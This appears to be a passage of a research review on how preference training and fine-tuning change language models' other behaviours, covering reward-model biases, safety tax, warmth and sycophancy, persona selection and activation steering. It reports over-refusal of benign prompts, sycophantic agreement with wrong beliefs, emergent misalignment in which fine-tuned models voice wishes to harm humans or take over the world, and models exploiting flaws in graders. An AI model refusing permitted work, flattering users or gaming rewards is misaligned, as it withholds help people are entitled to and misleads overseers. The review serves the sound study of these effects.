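Regressions on scores have the same problem with unmeasured traits as regressions on choices, so some researchers edit the responses instead. Wang and colleagues did this when they deleted headers to measure their effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) exaggerated one feature at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and compared people's preferences with those of models. It concluded that standard training magnifies small quirks in the data.

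A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from the judges, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

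To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. When they used 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, but when they used roughly 100,000, it largely disappeared. Models built on Qwen still differed from the other two with that much data, and a pair of reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

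One-word answers are an unusual test, and how much of this bias reaches a trained policy's ordinary responses is still unknown. The result still limits what anyone can learn from judgments alone, because two developers could use the same comparisons, estimate the same gradients and end up selecting for somewhat different values.

### Harmlessness and general approval

Judges who look for harm and users who vote for the answer they like can favor opposite responses to harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, while LMArena users penalized refusal more heavily than any other feature. Many of the LMArena refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material.

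Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on safety questions. It was right 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the votes in 1,000 of the comparisons where this feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas. Similar corrections changed the arena's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which is the gap between two models when one beats the other 66% of the time. Developers often mix several preference datasets, and mixing these two would both reward and penalize refusals.

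Even consistent judgments of harmlessness may miss some harms. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) measured which personality traits and jobs Llama 3 8B associated with the writers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. Training on HH-RLHF with three methods barely changed the overall pattern, and translating the training data into African American English didn't remove it. Associations with explicit mentions of race were easier to change. A plausible explanation is that the two responses in a pair seldom differ in what they imply about a dialect's speakers, so the judgments barely select for or against associations with dialect.

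### When judges disagree

Some disagreement between judges is error. Song (2026) reports in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that human judges often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn. Many developers therefore use language models as judges, but these tend to favour long responses, the response shown first, and the output of their own model family.

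Other disagreements are about taste, and an average can hide them. Among Community Alignment annotators, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. But when Movva and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient for each annotator, they estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model with a single score for everyone selects against this minority's preference. If the two groups were equally large and had equally strong preferences, the average coefficient would be zero, and the trait would look irrelevant even though everyone cared about it.

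Pooling judgments can also override a majority. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes, combining judges who use different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 55% of judges rank a joke above a plain answer and a plain answer above a refusal. The other 45% rank the plain answer first, the refusal second and the joke last. If each pair comes up equally often, the joke wins 55% of its comparisons and the plain answer wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers it to the refusal. The reward model will therefore score the plain answer highest, although most judges prefer the joke. The joke would have scored higher than the plain answer if the refusal had not been a candidate.

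## What else changes when a model is trained to be harmless or warm?

Preference data show which traits judges reward, but not how training a model hard for one trait affects its other traits. Several groups have tested this by training language models to be more harmless or warmer and measuring what else changed.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where side effects can arise differently than in preference optimization. A model that imitates text from another source can pick up any property of that text, even one that nobody noticed or that is uncorrelated with reward among the model's own responses.

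### Refusals and evasive answers

An early paper from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), described models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The way the data was collected contributed to this. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but rarely how to answer a sensitive question well.

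Since then, the crudest refusals have become rare. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. When Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced it in 2023, Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models refused only 0.4 to 2.8%. On medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found 16 explicit refusals in 3,600 responses by GPT-4o and 2 by the newer GPT-5.4. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models, but slightly more in a newer Qwen model.

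XSTest has also become too easy to measure what remains. The six models that almost never refused its questions still refused 15 to 45% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. Some fields fare much worse than others. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 42% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts. (The benign set has only twelve prompts, with five attempts at each.)

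Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On one difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting both as a side effect of training would overstate that effect almost fourfold.

Evasive answers are harder to count, but the problem Bai reported persists. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29% when one emotional sentence was added. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

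### Reasoning after safety training

Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while their larger models scored as well as before or better. Since then, larger models trained to reason at length have also lost performance. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They did this with two datasets, one with a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal and one with long reasoning.

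| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on safe responses with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training for reasoning made the model less safe, and training for safety made it reason less well. In cattle, that pattern would suggest a negative genetic correlation. But a fixed correlation should keep the ratio between the two changes roughly constant, and the ratio differed between the two datasets. For each point by which harmful answers fell, accuracy fell by 0.52 points with the short refusals and 0.24 points with the longer responses. The short refusals may have taught the model to think briefly as well as to refuse.

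Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether unfamiliar wording in the safety data caused the loss in reasoning accuracy. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on the short refusals cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model reworded the same data itself before training on it, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. The original data raised the model's safety score from 38.3% to 99.5%, and the reworded data raised it to 96.3%. Rewording therefore removed about three quarters of the accuracy loss and kept nearly all of the safety gain. It helped less with another dataset, where it raised accuracy after training only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

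Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses from the start. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters for safety and report no loss of general reasoning. This shows that a model can become safer without reasoning less well, but not that reinforcement learning alone prevents the loss, because their method also includes reasoning problems and removes the part of each safety update that would worsen reasoning.

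### Five warmer models

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports the best-known selection experiment on warmth. A revised version with an additional control appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers started with 3,667 responses from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each response in the voice of the user's closest friend without changing the facts, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites. To check that the models had become warmer, the team used a small language model to measure how much more probable their responses were after phrases such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters agreed that the new responses were warmer.

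The original and warm models answered 500 questions on each of trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, plus 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, with instructions to mark one wrong only if it matched a known wrong answer or contradicted the right one, so a gentler tone did not count as a mistake.

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The main average, 7.43 points, covers questions with no added personal context and comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks. A simple average over the five models gives 6.8. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

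The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Only part of that gap is extra agreement with the user, because the warm models also made more mistakes when users stated no belief. In that case the gap was 7.6 points in the same regression, so the wrong belief added 3.4 points.

Both abstracts give a much larger increase in error rates, 10 to 30 points, which neither version defines and which seems to describe the worse cases. The preprint breaks the results down by model, by nine contexts and by whether the user stated a wrong belief. Across these 90 combinations, the gaps range from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and only about a third exceed 10. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", also an extreme. The table shows the increase in errors, in points, for three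 of the conditions.

| Model | Plain question | User sounds sad | Sad, with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

All five models got worse, but the average hides a lot. Sadness doubled Qwen's gap and narrowed those of Mistral Small and GPT-4o.

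### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning does not seem to have made the models less capable in general. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their rates of refusing harmful requests changed by no more than two points.

Refusals of ordinary questions did change. The original Llama 70B declined to answer 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version declined 50. Llama 8B went from 708 to 56. Because the analysis leaves out refusals, the researchers graded the warm models on about 600 responses that the originals had avoided giving. Even if all of those were wrong, they would add less than five points to the error rate on medicine, and the other three models showed no such drop in refusals. (The count relies on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", so it may miss refusals in a friendlier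 style.)

Response length explains little of the gap in errors between the warm and original models. Warm responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter responses contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only lowers the average gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The researchers also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, a standing instruction that involves no training. The effects were weaker and less consistent. On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 4 points and Llama 70B's rose by 4. When users stated a wrong belief, Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, depending on the context. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of prompt to two other models and also got mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, but Llama 8B's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because detailed instructions helped it organize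 its work.

### Selecting in both directions

Animal researchers often breed one line for higher values of a trait and another for lower values, as in the medaka experiment with large and small fish. If a second trait covaries with the first, it should move in opposite directions in the two lines. Ibrahim and colleagues did the equivalent by training Qwen and Llama 70B on cold rewrites, which were concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

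Llama 70B behaved much as the theory predicts. On plain questions, its accuracy fell by 4.8 points after warmth training and rose by 7.1 after coldness training. Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.7 points after warmth training and by 1.2 after coldness training.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of tone from that of fine-tuning. If training on these conversations changes accuracy by the same amount in both lines, and warmth and coldness have equal and opposite effects, then half the difference between the lines is the effect of tone, and their average is the effect of fine-tuning. For Llama 70B, warmth would lower accuracy by about 6 points and fine-tuning would raise it by about 1. For Qwen, warmth would lower accuracy by about 4 points and fine-tuning by 5.5, so fine-tuning would account for more than half of the loss.

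The assumption of equal and opposite effects is doubtful. The original models may already have been closer to cold than to warm, which would have left coldness training less room to change them. The published version adds a cold GPT-4o, which performed about as well as the original. But coldness training was unstable, so the team had to use a lower learning rate than for the warm model, and the two kinds of training may not have been equally strong.

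### Did the rewrites change more than the tone?

GPT-4o might have introduced errors while making the responses warmer. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if none of the 50 contained errors, at 95% confidence up to 6% of the full set, or about 220 responses, could contain them.

Factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewrite are unlikely to explain the warm models' worse performance, though. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. A mistake such as a wrong date would usually have carried over into the cold responses, yet the cold models did about as well as the original models or better.

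The possibility that the warm rewrites softened claims is harder to rule out. The instructions for these rewrites were to give gentle comfort, "especially with challenging or complicated information", while GPT-4o's instructions for the cold rewrites were to remove reassurance. If a warm rewrite made a clear correction vague, the cold rewrite may have made it clear again. The warm models could therefore have learned from examples of tactful vagueness rather than from a warm tone as such.

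Neither line was trained on the original responses, so the comparison lacked the closest equivalent of an unselected control line. Shi and colleagues added this control using 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on either the unchanged responses or warm rewrites. Each cell shows the change in score, in points, for unchanged responses and then for warm ones.

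| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The honesty test checks whether a prompt can push a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. Overall, training on the unchanged responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. For models of this size, then, comparing a warm model with the untrained original can make warmth seem responsible for harm that comes from the training conversations themselves.

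This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Llama 8B, the only model in both studies, had almost no gap on plain questions in the first study. The larger models lost accuracy with warm rewrites and mostly kept it with cold ones, so the choice of conversations can't explain the loss. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and exact matching for several tests, where a chatty style can lower scores even if the model knows the answer. Their test of agreement with the user could detect only a small increase, because the original models already agreed more than 93% of the time. The experiment still needed would train the larger models on unchanged responses and test them on open-ended questions that include wrong beliefs.

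### A necessary trade-off?

Warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict when a question has a known answer. A friend can say that London is an understandable guess and that the capital of France is Paris. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation tend to occur together in human writing, and that fine-tuning amplifies this association. If so, different training data should be able to break it.

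Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote conversations so that users were blunt and skeptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Models trained on these conversations were warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful requests. Some of this drop in compliance may be evasion, since one model responded to a request for torture methods by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant.

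For factual accuracy, the evidence is less clear. Shi and colleagues wrote warm responses to 4,803 prompts that resembled their tests. After training on these, no model lost more than 3 points on misconceptions, trivia or medicine. But scores for empathy in counselling, on a five-point scale, rose by only 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, and fell by 0.39 for Qwen. Other measures of empathy showed more consistent gains. If training barely changes the trait it targets, stable accuracy is weak evidence about whether the two are linked. Honesty under pressure still fell by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the task reduced that loss in two models and turned it into a gain in the third.

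Shi and colleagues also ran the closest test of what preference optimization would do. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a judge model scoring responses for empathy and, to some extent, accuracy, but without reference answers. Empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. Scores for mathematics and resistance to misconceptions did not change, and medical knowledge improved slightly. This was a single run, so chance may account for some of these differences.

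## Why do separate behaviours change together?

Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, although a warm tone does not require mistakes. Breeders attribute such links between traits either to pleiotropy, where one gene affects both, or to linkage disequilibrium, where variants of separate genes tend to occur together. Both explanations have rough counterparts in language models. Two behaviours may depend on the same internal components, so training that alters those components to change one behaviour also changes the other. Or the two behaviours may have occurred together in the training text, as friendliness and reluctance to contradict often do in people's writing.

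These explanations overlap more in a model than in an animal. Neighbouring genes stay separate however long animals inherit them together. But if a network learns from text in which the same characters repeatedly show both behaviours, it may represent both with a single internal feature. The co-occurrence in the text would then have produced the shared machinery.

### Linking two behaviours through documents

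Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested whether text alone can create such a link. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum research and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the combined text, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. To test for the second behaviour, they asked ten new questions, such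 as one about a favourite tree, and sampled ten responses to each.

After both stages, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. It appeared in 0% of responses after training on the documents alone, and fine-tuning without the documents didn't produce it either. A model trained on the documents about Ducky seemed normal until fine-tuning taught it to talk like a rubber duck, after which it also encouraged users to let their friendships drift away.

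The researchers ran several variations on the Qwen model.

| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second behaviour after training on each of two similar behaviours | 0%, 9% | 0%, 10% | 4%, 0% |
| Second behaviour after only a prompt asking for the first | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| First behaviour after training on the second | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Third behaviour, which a separate set of documents linked to the second | 100% | 71% | 64% |

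Further fine-tuning in general can't explain the link. Training the Acaciawl model to prefer cats or eagles rarely made it prefer acacias, and training the Ducky model to explain science like Mickey Mouse rarely turned it against friendship.

Links also formed chains. A second set of documents, which didn't mention owls, described beings that love acacias and whose favourite city is Gumi, in South Korea. After training on both sets, a model fine-tuned only to prefer owls always named Gumi, even though a developer searching for documents containing both owls and Gumi would find nothing. Ordinary correlations don't necessarily form chains like this. If trait 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with trait 2, and trait 2 has the same correlation with trait 3, the correlation between traits 1 and 3 can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

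Teaching a model Ducky's voice also made it hostile to friendship, but teaching it the hostility did not bring out the voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the hostility examples may have discouraged the voice because they were written in plain prose.

However, the instructions for writing the documents presented the pairing of the two behaviours as an established fact, which goes further than mentioning them side by side. For Acaciawl, the instructions also included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. That rule could explain why cats and eagles had a weak effect. Ducky's instructions contained no such rule, so its selectivity is better evidence. The character also filled half of the training text, far more than any character does in real pretraining, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist in a realistic mixture.

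To test whether the link is one shared internal feature, the researchers looked for the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to each behaviour. Adding the first behaviour's direction while the model wrote also brought out the second behaviour. This still happened in up to 60 to 80% of responses after they removed the part of the first direction that overlapped with the second, so a simple overlap between the two directions isn't the whole explanation.

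### Emergent misalignment

Some behaviours change together even though nobody trained the model to link them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to give insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

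Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans) used reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference optimization. The model played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The reward was the model's own payoff against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect.

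The trained model then behaved more selfishly on three other tasks: the Dictator Game (in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money), a test of how someone weighs their own payoff against another person's, and a narcissism questionnaire. In the first two, the selfish choice again pays the player more, so the model may have learned only a rule about payoffs. The questionnaire involves no payoffs, so it is better evidence of a broader change.

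Reinforcement learning doesn't always spread bad behaviour this way. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were graded. The model sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but it did not become broadly misaligned. In 2025, however, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported broad misalignment in a model that learned to exploit its training tasks.

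### Does training select a character?

A popular explanation for these results is that training selects among characters the model can already imitate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this explanation in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, without claiming to have invented it. A base model has to learn to imitate many people and fictional characters in order to predict their text. Later training picks out and refines one such character, or persona, which the paper calls the Assistant. Each training example moves the Assistant towards the sort of character who would have given the response in that example.

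On this account, training a model on insecure code leads it to make threats because people who slip vulnerabilities into someone else's program are more likely than others to be malicious. The same reasoning would explain why models trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that there were 38 US states.

The hypothesis also explains why the wording of a request can affect what a model learns from training. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, providing it is no longer a sign of malice. Models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Developers call the use of these requests in training "inoculation prompting".

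#### How much do the examples reveal?

The argument resembles Bayesian updating, so it depends on how much more likely the training examples are under one explanation than another. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the programmers in the pretraining text are careful, 9% are careless and 1% are malicious. Careless and malicious programmers both write insecure code half the time, and careful ones almost never do. A long run of insecure examples rules out the careful programmer, but the probability of malice rises only to 10%, because careless and malicious programmers are equally likely to write such code. Now suppose the vulnerabilities look deliberate, so that a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a careless one to write each of them. Ten examples then raise the probability of malice to 99%.

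A dispute in the LessWrong comments on the essay *the persona selection model* concerns this difference. One commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the hypothesis could equally have explained a model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in the training data look malicious, and also pointed to the bird names. The commenter disagreed about the code, saying that programmers sometimes even give every user full access to a file, which the commenter found less justifiable, to make an error message go away. But the commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain this way. According to an estimate in a later reply, about a sixth of the insecure examples open up file access like this without being asked.

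The commenter also asked for predictions made in advance, and Hahm and colleagues ran their experiment partly to test one. They reasoned from the persona hypothesis that training a model on one of a character's behaviours should also produce the other, and it did. The result supports the mechanism only for characters that the researchers had planted. It doesn't show that ordinary side effects, such as the mistakes of warm models, arise in the same way.

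#### Evidence inside the models

If training selects a known character, researchers should find traces of that character inside the model. Miles Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. It became more active in misaligned versions of the model, and strengthening or weakening it changed how misaligned the model was. Marks and colleagues point out that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

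In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger. Boosting a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored almost normal behaviour.

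Both studies show that such features can control the behaviour, but not that they account for all of it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the persona's direction from a fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, so nearly half remained.

#### Rival explanations

A simpler account is that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with six models and four harmful datasets, in twelve combinations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's response, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. (That figure uses averages over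 groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship for single prompts is probably looser.)

They also rewrote three datasets, turning advice into code or code into advice without changing the content. This cut misalignment by about half on average. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same documents did. A character's bad deeds seem to matter less if the training data don't present them as an assistant's responses.

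Different harmful datasets don't always produce the same internal direction for misalignment, as would be expected if they all selected the same villainous character. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

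These results count against a single, all-purpose evil persona, but they are compatible with several narrower ones, or with a persona that appears mainly in situations like those in training. Distance also doesn't explain why bad code should lead to threats instead of, say, bad recipes. Li and colleagues predict where the behaviour will appear, while the persona hypothesis is meant to predict what it will be.

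Other researchers accept that personas matter but think the explanation is incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the hypothesis doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be. Marks and colleagues themselves discuss a "router", a simple mechanism that learns which persona to use in each conversation. If training rewarded engagement, a router could give each user the most engaging character, even if no single character wanted to engage everyone. Traits could then change together across users without belonging to one personality.

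### Pushing one behaviour and measuring the rest

Emergent misalignment concerns a few dramatic pairs of behaviours, but Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured thousands of ordinary pairs in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training, by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity as it generates text. They found the direction for each behaviour by comparing the activity on prompts that express it with the activity on prompts that suppress it.

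The researchers tried to steer 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Steering reliably changed 52 of them in each Gemma model and 47 in the Qwen model. They steered each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated the responses on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each rating against steering strength is one entry in a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

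Between 33% and 50% of the entries in the matrix were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. One broad pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. In this pattern, steering that made responses more elaborate increased initiative, explanation and examples together, and steering towards terseness reduced them. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

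Genetic covariance is symmetric, so when selection produces small changes at first, the effect of selecting for trait A on trait B should have the same sign as the effect of selecting for B on A. Steering often broke this rule, with opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs in which both effects were significant. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

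Steering a model towards behaviour A can increase behaviour B even if steering towards B reduces A. This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the one that detects it. Suppose the model's internal activity has only two dimensions, x and y. Steering towards A adds 1 to x, and steering towards B adds 1 to y. A response's score is x − y for A and x/2 + y for B. Steering towards A therefore raises the B score by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers the A score by 1.

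Ong and colleagues used the same idea to forecast side effects from ordinary responses. They estimated how an added direction changes as it passes through the network, then applied a detector for each behaviour. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. A cruder method, which only compares the two steering directions, scored 66 to 75% on its own top 10%, and in each model the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The forecasts ranked side effects only moderately well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. The judge model's ratings are another weak point, because they agreed well enough with a human rater's for only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

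#### Asking for a style

Prompting for a style has similar effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 adjectives that recent papers had used to instruct chatbots, such as "friendly", "expert" and "polite". They asked eight models to adopt each style and had a judge model compare the responses with neutral ones of similar length on all 13 styles. On styles the prompt hadn't requested, the win rate differed by an average of 16.6 points from the 50% expected if the two responses were equal.

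In everyday conversations, six of the models became noticeably less professional when asked to be friendly. Asking for helpfulness made responses more outgoing, but asking for outgoing responses made them less helpful.

Separate behaviours may change together because the same words affect how judges rate more than one trait. One Gemma model's friendly responses contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes, which made the responses seem less professional. This wording could raise the friendliness rating and lower the professionalism rating without any deeper link between the two traits. Cho and colleagues present this as a description rather than a proven cause, but it could apply to many traits that judges rate by impression.

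### Three matrices instead of one

Breeders need only one G matrix to predict the immediate response to selection on any combination of traits, but predicting how the behaviour of language models will change takes at least three.

| Matrix | What an entry measures | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled covariance | How two traits vary together in a model's responses to the same prompt | Always |
| Steering | How one trait changes when someone pushes another while the model writes | Often not |
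| Training | How one trait changes after training on another | Not necessarily |

The first matrix is the one in the covariance forecasts, and it differs from the second. Ong and colleagues also rated the behaviours in unsteered responses. Those ratings varied in about 30 independent ways, compared with about five for the effects of steering. The main pattern in ordinary responses also had little to do with the main pattern under steering. (The comparison pooled different prompts, so it isn't quite the covariance that the forecasts use.)

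Sampled covariance can also miss an effect of training entirely. After reading about Acaciawl, the model showed no love of either owls or acacias, so the two traits had no covariance in its responses. Even if both had appeared, the covariance formula treats each prompt separately, so it would predict that rewarding a love of owls in answers about animals leaves answers about trees unchanged. Those answers did change, because both kinds of answer depend on shared parameters, which give rise to the gradient inner products that link one response to another. Wang and colleagues' forecasts probably worked as well as they did because headings and lists did appear in the responses that the reward model scored.

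Steering is not a reliable substitute for training either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment that steered a model away from the misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training compensated by making the model rely more on the persona.

All three matrices can change. Genetic covariances change as selection proceeds, but developers can change a model's couplings much more abruptly. A thousand documents created the link between rubber ducks and friendship. After Hahm and colleagues trained the model to unlearn its hostility to friendship, later training on the duck's voice no longer brought out that hostility. The fine-tuning method can also matter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona when they trained a small set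 of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model on the same data.

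## How much variety and creativity do tuned models lose?

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Estimates of how much variety tuned models lose depend on the measure, and one measure can show a drop where another shows none.

### How researchers measure variety

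One way to measure variety is to count distinct word sequences, but response length distorts simple counts. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared older models with models from 2026 on vocabulary size and type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. GPT-3.5's short answers had a high ratio and a small vocabulary, while the newer models' longer answers had a low ratio and a large vocabulary. A longer text contains more different words but also repeats more of them. Karouzos and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the number of distinct sequences by the number expected from random draws of the same length.

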